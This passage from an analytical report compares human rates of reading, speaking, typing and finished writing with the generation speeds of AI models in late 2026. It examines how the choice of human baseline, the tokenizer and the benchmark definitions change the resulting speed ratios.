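The fivefold ratio isn't a fair comparison because the two rates again assume different context. The model's entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its own next token, while Shannon's estimate measures how uncertain a reader is. For a typist, the equivalent of the model's entropy would be the uncertainty that remains once we know the manuscript, which is close to zero because the typist copies it.

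Zheng and Meister's formula makes the mismatch clear:

information rate = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of a person's possible actions in the next second, and H(A|C) is the entropy that remains once we know the task and everything the person has done so far. H(A|C) is zero for someone who makes no mistakes. Wang and colleagues calculate entropy given the question and all the previous tokens, so their measure corresponds to H(A|C), which Zheng and Meister subtract as noise.

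A model's entropy also depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. At zero temperature, it always picks the most likely token, so the entropy is zero. The model could still write a correct proof at 100 tokens per second, but its rate by this measure would be zero bits per second.

High entropy isn't a reliable sign of an important decision either. In an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), a model choosing between "company" and "company's" can have high entropy even though the two options mean almost the same thing. The paper proposes replacing uncertain tokens and letting the model continue, to see which replacements change the outcome. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens involved in planning had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were involved in planning.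 Many of the others reflected different ways to phrase the same step.

Later work has made the interpretation less certain. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) argues that the usual entropy figure combines three kinds of choice, which it calls scaffolding, routing and content. In its example, "Wait, let me reconsider: the total is 12", deciding to reconsider is quite different from choosing a number. The paper cites an experiment by Candussio and colleagues in which selecting tokens by entropy worked no better than selecting them at random, once the effects of formatting and numbers were removed. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus on what entropy measures in reasoning, and notes that nearly all the studies use mathematics problems.

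A fairer comparison would use the same outside predictor, such as another language model, to measure the bits in a person's writing and in a model's reasoning. If the model repeated itself or copied out formulas, its tokens would carry fewer bits, and its speedup would shrink. This would correct for some of the wordiness that Steinhardt worried about.

A rate in bits per second doesn't measure how much thinking someone has done, because bits measure only how unpredictable the result is. The answer to 37 × 43 is certain from the question, so "1,591" carries no information for anyone who can already multiply, but a person still has to work it out. Much of mathematics and programming consists of working out what follows from what is already known, so a baseline for reasoning needs to reflect the work it took to reach a result.

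## Records of how much people write in a working day

One way to count that work is to divide the finished words by all the working time that went into them, including the hours when nobody wrote anything. This is the net output rate, and it is the lowest of the human baselines by a wide margin. For someone who finishes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day, it is:

1,000 words × 4/3 tokens per word ÷ 28,800 seconds = 0.046 tokens per second

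Someone who writes a thousand words in a working day averages about a ninth of the rate at which Karat's volunteers composed replies at a keyboard. A model writing 100 tokens per second would be about 2,200 times as fast as that person. A thousand words a day is only a round number, though, and good records of how much people write in a day are scarce.

### Boice's studies of academic writers

Most of the evidence about academics comes from Robert Boice, a behavioural psychologist who in the 1980s and 1990s tried to help colleagues write more. Sword (2016), in *Write every day!*, went back to his original articles and found that writing guides still rely on them heavily, although nobody has replicated the studies.

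For an experiment published in 1983, Boice recruited academics in Albany, New York, who had published recently but had trouble finishing writing projects. One group agreed to do only essential writing for ten weeks. The other two groups scheduled five writing sessions a week, but at first wrote only when they felt like it. After two or three weeks, Boice asked one of these groups to write in every session whatever their mood. He gave the other a quota of three pages per session, and anyone who missed it had to send $15 to an organisation they despised.

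Krashen (2002) separated the results by phase in *Optimal Levels of Writing Management*. The conversions below assume an eight-hour day and 250 words to a page, about what a double-spaced typed page holds.

| Condition | Pages per day | Words per day | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked not to write | 0.1–0.2 | 25–50 | 0.001–0.002 |
| Writing only when in the mood | 0.3–0.4 | 75–100 | 0.003–0.005 |
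| Writing in every session, no quota | 0.9 | 225 | 0.010 |
| Three pages per session or a $15 fine | 3.2 | 800 | 0.037 |

The highest figure mostly reflects the quota. Boice demanded three pages a day and got 3.2, so a quota of two or four might have produced a different rate. The pages were also drafts, possibly handwritten, and the academics counted them themselves. Only 27 of the 42 volunteers finished, nine in each group. Summaries of the study also differ. Sword describes the middle group as writing only when in the mood and gives its output as 0.8 pages a day, while Krashen gives 0.3 for the phase when they wrote only in the mood and 0.9 for the regular sessions that followed.

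Boice also had people list their new ideas, which gives a check on whether more pages meant more thinking. By Krashen's calculation, people who faced a fine wrote about three and a half times as many pages as people who wrote regularly without one, but had only about twice as many ideas. The measure is crude, since people decided for themselves what counted as an idea and listed no more than four a day. Still, the result suggests that pages are a poor measure of thought, even among similar writers doing similar work.

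The most quoted figures come from Boice's 1989 study of new academics he had identified as chronic procrastinators. Those who carried on as usual supposedly produced 17 pages in a year, while those who wrote daily and had Boice check on them twice a week produced 157. Sword found these numbers in the article only indirectly, in a chart that is hard to read. At 250 words per page and 2,000 working hours a year, these page counts come to 0.0008 and 0.007 tokens per second.

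The daily sessions lasted 30 minutes on average, or about 125 hours over a year of 250 working days. If people kept to that schedule, writing 157 pages in those 125 hours works out to about 5 words per minute (0.12 tokens per second), roughly a quarter of the speed at which Karat's volunteers composed short replies. Averaged over the whole working year, the rate drops to 0.007 tokens per second, because people spent the other fifteen-sixteenths of their working time teaching, doing research or in meetings.

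Boice (1997), in *Which Is More Productive, Writing in Binge Patterns of Creative Illness*, compared academics who wrote in long, exhausting bursts with similar colleagues who wrote briefly every day. According to Sword, the binge writers produced only about a sixth as many pages. However, Boice openly campaigned for daily writing, and Sword interviewed several very productive academics who write in binges.

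Sword's own evidence covers many more people, but it records their writing habits, not how many pages they wrote. She interviewed 100 successful academics and collected questionnaires from 1,223 other academics, students and university writers. Only about one in eight said they wrote, or tried to write, every weekday, so multiplying someone's output on a good writing day by the number of working days in a year could overstate how much they write.

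### Published papers and books

Published work avoids the problem of rough drafts. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 250-day working year on one paper of 8,000 words:

8,000 × 4/3 ÷ (125 × 28,800) = 0.003 tokens per second

This is 64 words a day. The weak part of the estimate is the assumed 125 days. If the work took 60 days, the rate would be 0.006. If three authors each spent 125 days on the paper, it would be 0.001 per person. The rate also depends on whether the word count includes reference lists and appendices, which can add far more words to the main text.

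Books seem to give similar rates. Kevin Kenny, a historian, told Sword that a book takes him five to seven years, and that he spends far more time sifting and organising his material than gathering it or writing. If a book had 100,000 words and took six years of 2,000 working hours, the rate would also be 0.003 tokens per second. He presumably taught during those years too, so the rate for the hours he spent on the book would be higher.

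### Logs of everything typed

Monitoring software gives better daily totals than people's own page counts, because it counts every keystroke. It also counts far more than finished text, including email, search queries and sentences the writer later deletes.

*Examining workweek variations in computer usage patterns* (Roh, Esomonu and colleagues, 2023) covers two years of computer-use records from 789 office staff at an energy company in Texas, including accountants, geologists and engineers. They typed about 427 to 445 words a day from Monday to Thursday and 372 on Friday, after adjustment for time at the computer. That is 0.017 to 0.021 tokens per second over an eight-hour day. Typing a day's words would take less than nine minutes at 52 words per minute, the average in Dhakal and colleagues' typing test.

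These are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very heavy typists, so the ordinary average was higher, perhaps much higher. The software also counted a word only when a space followed a run of letters, which would miss most of what an accountant enters in a spreadsheet.

An older study by Liu, Conlon and colleagues, *Quantifying the Use of Keyboard/Mouse through Intranet*, found more typing. It logged one working day for each of 98 non-clerical staff at an engineering firm, who pressed an average of 5,086 keys, with a range from 203 to 18,242. At four characters per token, the average would be 1,272 tokens, or 0.044 tokens per second. This is an upper limit on the text the staff produced, because the count includes shortcuts, arrow keys and the Shift key.

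The sample probably raises the average as well. The researchers emailed 591 people and got data from 115, and if someone ran the software on several days, they kept only the day with the longest recording. One day is also a short period to measure, since *Computer Input Devices* (2004) followed 27 professionals for an average of 17 working days each and found that the same person varied considerably from day to day.

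To get from keystrokes to finished text, we have to subtract deletions. For *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work*, de Jong, Bonvanie and colleagues (2020) used software to log the typing of staff at a Dutch university for six weeks. Backspaces as a share of keystrokes rose by about 1.6 percentage points over two hours of continuous typing, so the right allowance for deletions varies even within a morning. If we assume that 8% of keystrokes are backspaces and that each removes one character, then 16 of every 100 keystrokes (8 backspaces and the 8 characters they delete) add nothing to the finished text. That would reduce the engineers' 0.044 tokens per second to about 0.037. This estimate doesn't account for paragraphs that a writer selects and deletes all at once, or for drafts that the writer never shares.

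De Jong and colleagues wanted to study fatigue during long stretches of typing, so they kept only people with more than 30 stretches of at least 45 minutes. This excluded 23 of their 45 volunteers. Some had typed on other computers, but many were PhD students and postdoctoral researchers who spent their time on work such as teaching and collecting data. A baseline taken from typing would describe a small part of these researchers' work.

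### Words spoken and words met in a day

People talk far more than they write. To count spoken words, psychologists have participants carry a small recorder through the day that switches itself on at intervals, typically for 30 seconds every 12 minutes. Researchers then transcribe the clips. That schedule captures about one twenty-fourth of the day, so they multiply the word count by 24 to estimate the total.

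Mehl and colleagues used this method in 2007 and reported that men and women both spoke about 16,000 words a day. Their 396 participants were all college students, most of them in one Texas city. *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with 2,197 other people aged 10 to 94, from 22 samples in four countries. The averages were lower: 11,950 words a day for men and 13,349 for women. Individuals ranged from fewer than 100 words a day to more than 120,000.

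Averaged over both sexes, the newer figure is 12,792 words a day:

12,792 × 4/3 ÷ 57,600 seconds in 16 waking hours = 0.30 tokens per second

The 2007 figure would be 0.37. At 150 words per minute, 12,792 words takes 85 minutes to say, so most people are silent for most of the day. These counts include all speech, from lectures to talking to a dog, and many of the participants were students or retired, so they measure how much language people produce in a day rather than how much they produce at work.

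People hear and read many more words than they speak. Bohn and Short estimated in *Measuring Consumer Information* that in 2008 the average American received 100,500 words a day from television, radio, print, phones, computers and other media. They multiplied the time people spent on each medium by its words per minute and summed the results. Their abstract gives the national total as 1,080 trillion words a year, but this must be a mistake, because only the 10,845 trillion in their table matches 100,500 words per person per day.

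Over 16 waking hours, 100,500 words is 2.3 tokens per second, less than half the reading baseline of 5.3. Bohn and Short counted every word that reached someone's eyes or ears, even if the television was on while the person wasn't paying attention or was answering email, so the total doesn't measure how much people took in. They left out face-to-face conversation and everything people read or heard at work. Much of the total was speech. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that moving pictures supplied 47.6% of the words and the internet 24.7%.

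The blog post *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* estimates that someone with a language-heavy desk job processes 381,000 tokens a day, or 6.6 per second while awake. Of these, 197,000 come from reading and other media, 51,000 from conversation and 133,000 from inner speech. The post presents the total as a reasonable upper bound. It assumes that people talk silently to themselves for 40% of their waking hours, but the beeper studies it cites found inner speech in about 20 to 23% of sampled moments. Using 23% lowers the total to about 324,000, or 5.6 per second. The estimate does not count writing separately, but a thousand written words would add only 1,333 tokens, about a third of one per cent.

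| What the record counts | Amount per day | Hours in the average | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media words outside work, United States, 2008 (Bohn and Short) | 100,500 words | 16 | 2.3 |
| Spoken words, students (Mehl and colleagues) | about 16,000 words | 16 | 0.37 |
| Spoken words, mixed ages (Tidwell and colleagues) | 12,792 words | 16 | 0.30 |
| All keystrokes, engineering firm (Liu, Conlon and colleagues) | 5,086 keys | 8 | at most 0.044 |
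| Words typed, energy company (Roh and colleagues) | 372–445 words | 8 | 0.017–0.021 |
| One 8,000-word paper in 125 days (illustration) | 64 words | 8 | 0.003 |

The media rate is nearly 800 times the rate for the paper. Compared with the paper's 0.003 tokens per second, a model writing 100 tokens per second would be about 34,000 times as fast as a human, but the same model is only 19 times as fast as a person reading.

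### What the net output rate includes

A person composing at 19 words per minute, the rate in Karat's study, could write 8,000 words in about seven hours. In the illustration, the paper took 1,000 hours. Writing is slower when the material is difficult, and authors rewrite most sentences more than once. But even if the writing took ten times as long, 930 hours would remain for other work.

Researchers spend some of that time thinking about the problem. The rest includes reading other people's papers, running experiments, writing code that never appears in the text, attending meetings, answering referees and following ideas that don't work. All of this lowers the net output rate, but much of it has little to do with how fast the researcher thinks. For example, a biologist may wait three weeks for cells to grow, and an AI system that needed the same cells would have to wait too.

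The rate also depends on how long the finished text is. A mathematician who spends a year on a four-page proof has a much lower rate than one who writes a long survey in the same time. Someone who improves a 10,000-word draft by cutting 2,000 words lowers their rate by a fifth.

Supporters of the net output rate can answer that an employer pays for the whole day and gets the finished text. A company that wants to know how many reports it will have by December does not need to know how fast its analysts type or talk to themselves. The reading, meetings and abandoned drafts are part of what it pays for in each report. On this view, a strength of the rate is that it can be calculated without assuming which hours count as thinking.

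That is a good argument for measuring delivery by net output rate, but the model's rate then has to be net too. As with composing rates, dividing a model's 100 tokens per second by a person's 0.003 would compare everything the model writes, including commands to other programs and text it later discards, with the small part of a person's work that survives.

### Counting all of the model's time

Suppose an AI system delivers an acceptable 8,000-word paper 24 hours after it starts. The 24 hours include reading, reasoning, waiting for programs to run and rewriting. Its net output rate is:

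8,000 × 4/3 ÷ 86,400 seconds = 0.12 tokens per second

This is 42 times the person's rate, not 34,000 times, even if the system writes at 100 tokens per second whenever it is generating text. The length of the paper no longer matters, because it appears on both sides of the division:

ratio of net output rates = person's total working time ÷ model's total running time

Dividing a thousand hours by 24 also gives 42, because the tokens cancel out if both papers are the same length. If the model pads its paper to 16,000 words, its net output rate doubles without benefiting anyone, so comparing times is safer than comparing word counts.

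The system's total time must also include failed attempts. If only one in four 24-hour attempts produces an acceptable paper, and the system makes the attempts one after another, it needs 96 hours on average and the ratio falls to about 10. If someone then spends 16 hours finding out which paper is acceptable, the total rises to 112 hours and the ratio falls to about 9.

The count should also include the time people spend on failed projects. The 125 days in the illustration cover only a paper that succeeded. A researcher who also spent 60 days on a project that failed needed 185 days per finished paper, and leaving out those 60 days would make people look faster than they are. A record of a whole career would include such days automatically, since it would divide everything the researcher published by all the hours they worked.

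### Working hours

A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while a model can run for all 168. An AI system working at human speed could therefore produce about 4.2 times as much per week as the employee. It could do a month of full-time human work, about 170 hours, in roughly a week.

It is easy to apply this adjustment twice by mistake. Someone who writes 1,000 words a day, five days a week, has a net output rate of 0.046 tokens per second over working hours but 0.011 over the whole week. A speedup ratio based on 0.011 already includes the factor of 4.2 for the model's extra running time, so multiplying by 4.2 again would overstate the model's advantage. It is clearer to base the ratio on working hours and give the extra running time separately.

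Researchers may also work more than 40 hours a week. Academics told Sword that they wrote before breakfast, after dinner and, in one case, until two or three in the morning. For someone who works 60 hours a week, the factor is 2.8.

The model gets the full factor only if it can work unattended. If it needs an answer from a person at six in the evening, it may have to wait until nine the next morning, losing 15 of the 16 hours a day it would otherwise have gained.

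## Measured model speeds and the ratio each baseline gives

Most of the examples so far have used a model that writes 100 tokens per second, a realistic speed for late 2026. In early November, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote between 67 and 94 tokens per second. But the measured speed of the same model can vary widely, depending on who runs it, how busy their computers are and how the tester counts.

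### Timing a model's output

The time a model takes to answer has two parts:

seconds to finish = time to first token + number of tokens ÷ steady rate

The time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply. The IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, lists network delays, authentication, queueing and prefill as parts of this wait. Prefill takes most of this time when the service is quiet and the prompt is short, but queueing may take longer when the service is busy. The steady rate, which this report has so far called "generation speed", is the speed at which tokens arrive after the first.

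In April 2023, Lev McKinney ran a simple test for Steinhardt's forecast to separate the fixed delay from the time per token. He asked each model to count from 1 to n, for n from 100 to 1,900 in steps of 100, and cut it off after n tokens. He then fitted a straight line to the recorded times. The line's intercept includes the fixed delay, and its slope is the time per token. For GPT-4, the slope was about 0.12 seconds, which is 493 tokens per minute or 8.2 per second. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 27 tokens per second.

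Counting may no longer be a good test of model speed. Many services now use speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and has the model check them. Text that is easy to guess therefore comes out faster, and a list of consecutive numbers is among the easiest to guess.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses varied prompts for this reason. It tests each service every six hours with prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens and with tasks that take several turns, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. It forbids providers from recognising its requests and giving them special treatment, and checks for this by sending the same requests from other accounts.

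On 3 November 2026, Artificial Analysis changed its definition of output speed from the steady rate to total output tokens divided by the full duration of the request, including the wait for the first token. If a model waits 2 seconds and then writes 100 tokens per second, its speed was 100 under the old definition for an answer of any length, but is now 71 for a 500-token answer and 96 for a 5,000-token answer. The steady rate is better for judging how fast a model thinks, while the new definition is better for judging how long a user waits.

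Load matters because providers process many requests at once, which usually slows each one. In a separate test that increases the number of simultaneous requests, Artificial Analysis reports total throughput and the speed of a single request separately. vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running models, reported 163 tokens per second for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B with one request at a time, while Artificial Analysis' November figure for that model is 59. The vLLM project was advertising its software, and the tests differ in more than load, but a user could plausibly see either speed.

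Speeds also change over time. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting wrote 54 tokens per second in September 2026 and 67 in early November. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 slowed from about 50 tokens per second shortly after release to about 20 later, according to tracking data collected by the researcher Fabien Roger.

### Speeds in November 2026

The table gives speeds from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* on 4 November 2026. The setting in brackets controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The last column is the estimated time to finish a 500-token answer, including any time spent reasoning.

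| Model | Tokens per second | Seconds to finish a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 30 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 50 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 356 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | 158 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 633 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 139 | 456 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 235 | 282 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,178 | 4 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 1 |

These figures appear to use the old definition. For Opus 5.5, for example, the leaderboard gives a wait of 627.3 seconds before the answer and a total of 632.6 seconds. The difference of 5.3 seconds is the time it takes to generate 500 tokens at 94 tokens per second.

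Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' combined test of ability, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57, each the highest score for its company. Mercury 2.5 and Celeris-1 had no score, so their speeds don't show how fast a highly capable model can run. The fastest model with a score was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which wrote 428 tokens per second and scored 14.

By 23 November, the newer models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had moved to the top of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, but the leaderboard had also replaced tokens per second with minutes per task. The older models are therefore a better source for the ratios here.

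Users can also pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from Claude Opus 5.5, at $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic says the model is the same and the gain is mostly in the steady rate, not the time to first token. If Opus 5.5 normally writes 94 tokens per second, fast mode could reach 235, though the 2.5 multiplier is Anthropic's own figure and an upper limit. Anthropic makes the same offer for Fable 5.2 in the documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool.

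Specialised hardware can run the same kind of model much faster. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay about how far generation speeds could still rise, cites the chip company Cerebras running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,500 tokens per second. On the November leaderboard, Llama 3.3 70B ran at 89 tokens per second.

### The ratio for each human baseline

The next table shows five model speeds divided by human rates from earlier sections, converted at 4/3 tokens per word. The first speed is a round figure of 100 tokens per second. The others are the speeds of GPT-6 Astra (max), Opus 5.5 (max) at normal speed, Opus 5.5 at the upper limit of fast mode, and Celeris-1.

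| Human baseline | Human tokens per second | Model at 100 | Astra, 67 | Opus 5.5, 94 | Opus 5.5 fast, up to 235 | Celeris-1, 1,581 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner speech, Korba's extended count (4,200 words per minute) | 93 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 17 |
| Inner speech, Korba's fragments (380) | 8.4 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 28 | 190 |
| Silent reading (238) | 5.3 | 19 | 13 | 18 | 44 | 300 |
| Talking (150) | 3.3 | 30 | 20 | 28 | 71 | 470 |
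| Copying at a keyboard (52) | 1.16 | 87 | 58 | 81 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Composing replies at a keyboard (19) | 0.42 | 240 | 160 | 220 | 560 | 3,700 |
| 1,000 finished words in an eight-hour day | 0.046 | 2,200 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 5,100 | 34,000 |
| An 8,000-word paper in 125 working days | 0.0030 | 34,000 | 23,000 | 32,000 | 79,000 | 530,000 |

Korba's extended count consists mostly of words people added afterwards, so the first row isn't evidence that people think nearly as fast as a model writes. The reading row uses the measured average; using Steinhardt's 300 words per minute instead would lower the ratio from 19 to 15. Counting ordinary words instead of the typist's standard five-character word would raise the copying ratio from 87 to 97.

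GPT-4 was about as fast as a person in 2023 by Steinhardt's baseline. By the same baseline, GPT-6 Astra ran at about 8 times human speed in November 2026, and Opus 5.5 at about 11 times. Both had already passed his median forecast for 2030, which was 5 times human speed, but were still within the range he gave a 50% chance.

### Which inputs change the ratio most

| What changes | From | To | Effect on the ratio |
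|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the test, GPT-6 Astra | 54 tokens per second | 67 | 1.2 times |
| Tokens per English word | 1.22 | 2 | 1.6 times |
| Choice of leading model | Astra, 67 | Sonnet 5.5, 139 | 2.1 times |
| Fast mode, Opus 5.5 | 94 | up to 235 | up to 2.5 times |
| Provider and load, Qwen 3.5 397B | 59 | 163 | 2.8 times |
| Human baseline, if someone timed it over seconds or minutes | 380 words per minute | 19 | 20 times |
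| Fastest service instead of a leading model | Astra, 67 | Celeris-1, 1,581 | 24 times |
| Any human baseline in the table | Korba's extended count | The 125-day paper | 32,000 times |

The choice of human baseline affects the ratio far more than anything else, unless the comparison includes the very fastest services. Changing the baseline can change the ratio twentyfold, even excluding the extended count and the day-long averages, while swapping one leading model for another changes it about twofold.

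The effects also multiply, so someone could choose inputs to get a low ratio or a high one. Dividing Astra's 67 tokens per second by 380 words per minute at 2 tokens per word gives 5, while dividing Sonnet 5.5's 139 by 19 words per minute at 1.22 tokens per word gives 360. Each input comes from a measurement or a published guess, though 2 tokens per word would be a poor fit for Astra.

Apart from the date, the number of tokens per word has the smallest effect on the ratio, but an error in it is easy to miss. Until 3 November, Artificial Analysis counted every model's output with the same OpenAI tokenizer, so a Claude model's 94 tokens per second were OpenAI tokens, and 4/3 tokens per word was a reasonable conversion. Artificial Analysis now uses the token counts that each provider reports. Recent Claude tokenizers produce roughly 50% more tokens from the same text, so a Claude model that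 wrote 94 tokens per second by the old count could write about 140 by the new one without writing any faster. Its ratio to the reader's 5.3 tokens per second would rise from 18 to 26 unless the reader's speed were also converted at about 2 tokens per word.

### Comparing like with like

Every ratio in the large table uses the model's generation speed as the numerator, but only some of the human activities resemble generation. The table below instead uses the model's speed at the task closest to each activity.

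| Human activity | Closest equivalent for a model | Ratio using generation speed | Ratio using the equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (5.3 tokens per second) | Prefill, about 10,000 tokens per second | 19 | about 1,900 |
| Inner speech in fragments (8.4) | Reasoning tokens, 100 | 12 | 12 |
| Composing (0.42) | Delivered answer, with 10,000 reasoning tokens before 500 answer tokens, 4.8 | 240 | 11 |
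| Writing an 8,000-word paper in 125 days (0.0030) | Delivering an acceptable paper in 24 hours, 0.12 | 34,000 | 42 |

#### Reading and prefill

Providers rarely need to publish a prefill speed, but the wait for the first token gives a rough estimate. On the 4 November leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning switched off started its answer after 0.99 seconds. Artificial Analysis' default prompt at the time was about 10,000 tokens long, which implies a prefill speed of about 10,000 tokens per second. The real speed is probably higher, because the wait also includes network delays and queueing, but it could be lower if the provider had stored part of the prompt from an earlier request.

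A person reading at 238 words per minute would need 32 minutes for the same 10,000 tokens, about 1,900 times as long as the model takes. The usual reading ratio of 19 therefore understates how quickly a model takes in text by a factor of about 100. Someone studying a difficult paper at 1 to 3 tokens per second would need one to three hours. Only the model's answers can show whether it understood the text as well as the person did.

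#### Inner speech and reasoning tokens

Reasoning tokens are the part of a model's output most like a person silently talking through a problem. At 100 tokens per second, a model writes them 12 times as fast as people reported fragments of inner speech, and 20 to 33 times as fast as people say full sentences to themselves. Full sentences may be the better comparison for models that write out their reasoning at length.

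The steady rate measures only how fast Astra writes its answer, because OpenAI doesn't show the model's reasoning tokens to the user. The newer definition of output speed includes the hidden tokens and the time spent writing them. By that definition, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives 45 tokens per second at the highest reasoning setting on 23 November. That is 5 times the rate of Korba's fragments and 9 to 15 times the rate of full silent sentences. The measured time includes the wait before the model starts reasoning, so the model probably reasons somewhat faster than this.

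#### Composing and delivered answers

A model that writes 10,000 reasoning tokens and then a 500-token answer, at a steady 100 tokens per second, takes 100 seconds to reason and 5 seconds to answer, excluding prefill. It delivers 500 answer tokens in 105 seconds, or 4.8 per second, slightly slower than a person reads.

The answer is about 375 words long. A person composing at 19 words per minute would take 20 minutes to write it, so the model is 11 times as fast. The general rule is:

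ratio for delivered text = (generation speed ÷ composing rate) × (answer tokens ÷ all tokens generated)

Here the ratio is 237 × 500 ÷ 10,500, or about 11. It would have been 237 if the model had answered without reasoning. With the same 500 and 10,500 tokens, the ratio would be 8 for Astra at 67 tokens per second, 11 for Opus 5.5, up to 26 for Opus 5.5 in fast mode, and 178 for Celeris-1.

This ratio may be unfair to the model, because the people who composed at 19 words per minute were writing short replies, and a question that takes 10,000 reasoning tokens is probably harder. If the person first had to produce 10,000 tokens of inner speech at 380 words per minute, they would need another 20 minutes and the ratio would rise to 23. But there is no reason to expect a person to need as many tokens as the model. The extra time could range from almost none, for someone who saw the answer at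 once, to hours, for someone who had to work it out on paper.

The reasoning setting can matter more than the generation speed. Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 49 tokens per second on the lowest setting and 45 on the highest, but the first token of the answer arrived after 3 seconds on the lowest and 200 on the highest. Writing 500 tokens adds about 10 seconds, for totals of roughly 13 and 211 seconds. The person takes 20 minutes, so the model is about 90 times as fast on the lowest setting and 6 times as fast on the highest.

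The difference is smaller on longer tasks but still large. Artificial Analysis puts Astra's average time per task at 3.1 minutes on the lowest setting and 19.2 on the highest. It calculates these times from token counts and speeds instead of timing each task, according to its *Benchmarking Methodology*. The times imply about 9,000 and 52,000 tokens per task. The highest setting raises Astra's score from 43 to 57 but lowers the ratio.

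#### Daily output and delivered work

The fair comparison for a person's daily output is a model's daily output. If the model in the worked example answered similar questions one after another for eight hours, it would deliver 274 answers, or about 103,000 words. That is about 100 times the output of a person who finishes 1,000 words a day, rather than 2,200 times. The ratio is lower still if some of the answers are wrong or if somebody has to combine them into a single report.

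For a long project, generation speed may have little effect on the ratio. The hypothetical paper took a person 1,000 hours and an AI system 24, a ratio of 42. Suppose the system spent 8 of its 24 hours generating tokens and the rest waiting for programs to run. Fast mode at its full 2.5 times speed would cut the 8 hours to 3.2 and the total to 19.2, which would raise the ratio only to 52. Even if the model generated text instantly, the other 16 hours would limit the ratio to about 63.

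## Timing people and models on the same task

For the hypothetical 8,000-word paper, dividing the person's total time by the model's gave a ratio without needing to measure human speed in tokens. The same method can work for any task that both can do. One view is that forecasters should drop tokens per second and compare finishing times at equal quality.

### The argument over clock speeds

Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objected to using chip clock speeds and synapse firing rates to compare how fast AIs and humans think, a much cruder method than counting tokens per second. The chips that run AI models tick about a billion times a second, while synapses in the brain typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, so some people conclude that AI systems think at least ten million times faster than humans.

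Erdil pointed out that a chip can't finish anything useful in one tick. To produce a token, a language model multiplies large matrices one after another. On Nvidia's A100 chip, a multiplication that uses the hardware efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds, or about 140,000 ticks. A model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer therefore needs at least 20 milliseconds per token, which limits one stream to 50 tokens per second. That is about nine times the reader's 5.3, far less than ten million times. The limit of 50 no longer holds, but even Celeris-1 is only 300 times as fast as the reader.

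Erdil also claimed that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He put the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and the computation needed to generate a token at 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations, so a brain has enough power to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. This argument is weaker because, as one commenter objected, the brain estimate describes internal activity rather than output, and nobody can write or think 1,000 tokens per second.

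Erdil's better argument is that developers can trade quality for speed, for example by giving a model fewer layers. GPT-3.5 wrote faster than GPT-4, but he would still say that GPT-4 "thinks faster" on any task that takes real thought. He added that anyone who judges by output speed alone should also conclude that a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4.

A commenter replied that thinking speed still makes sense for tasks that both people and language models can do. If only one of them can solve a problem, their speeds on it can't be compared. The commenter thought that models were 10 to 100 times as fast as people on tasks that both can do. The natural tasks to use are the harder ones in this group, which rules out the calculator.

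A comparison of human and model speed has to cover a fairly narrow class of tasks, because the ratio varies enormously between tasks. Erdil estimated that a model wrote text about 20 times as fast as a person types, while computers multiply numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people. The ratio can also vary within one task, depending on how much time is allowed. According to Erdil, chess programs on ordinary computers in 1997 needed orders of magnitude more time to match the best players. Another commenter added that giving both sides more time used to favour the humans, who searched fewer moves but chose them better.

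A more basic limitation is that timing only works for tasks a model can already do, and forecasters mostly want to know about tasks that no model has done yet. One commenter expected that an AI able to found a company would look up tax law, write job adverts and redesign a prototype 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, except when it had to wait for other people. Nobody can time such an AI, so the estimate has to be based on a general idea of how fast AI systems run. Another commenter argued that if a plain language model became able to do research on its own, we could predict its speed from what we know of such models, but that one that needed a lot of extra searching might be slow.

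This is a good reason to keep measuring tokens per second. But estimating a finishing time also requires knowing how many tokens the task will take, which is much harder to predict.

### Why a token isn't a fixed amount of thought

Models differ in how much computation they use per token. Erdil's figures for the leading models of 2024 span a factor of ten, and small models use far less. A small model that writes 400 tokens per second may therefore do less computation per second than a large one that writes 70.

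Models also need different numbers of tokens for the same problem. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos may cost five times as much per token as Claude Opus, but can solve the same problem with fewer tokens, which offsets much of the difference. Using fewer tokens may also let Mythos finish sooner.

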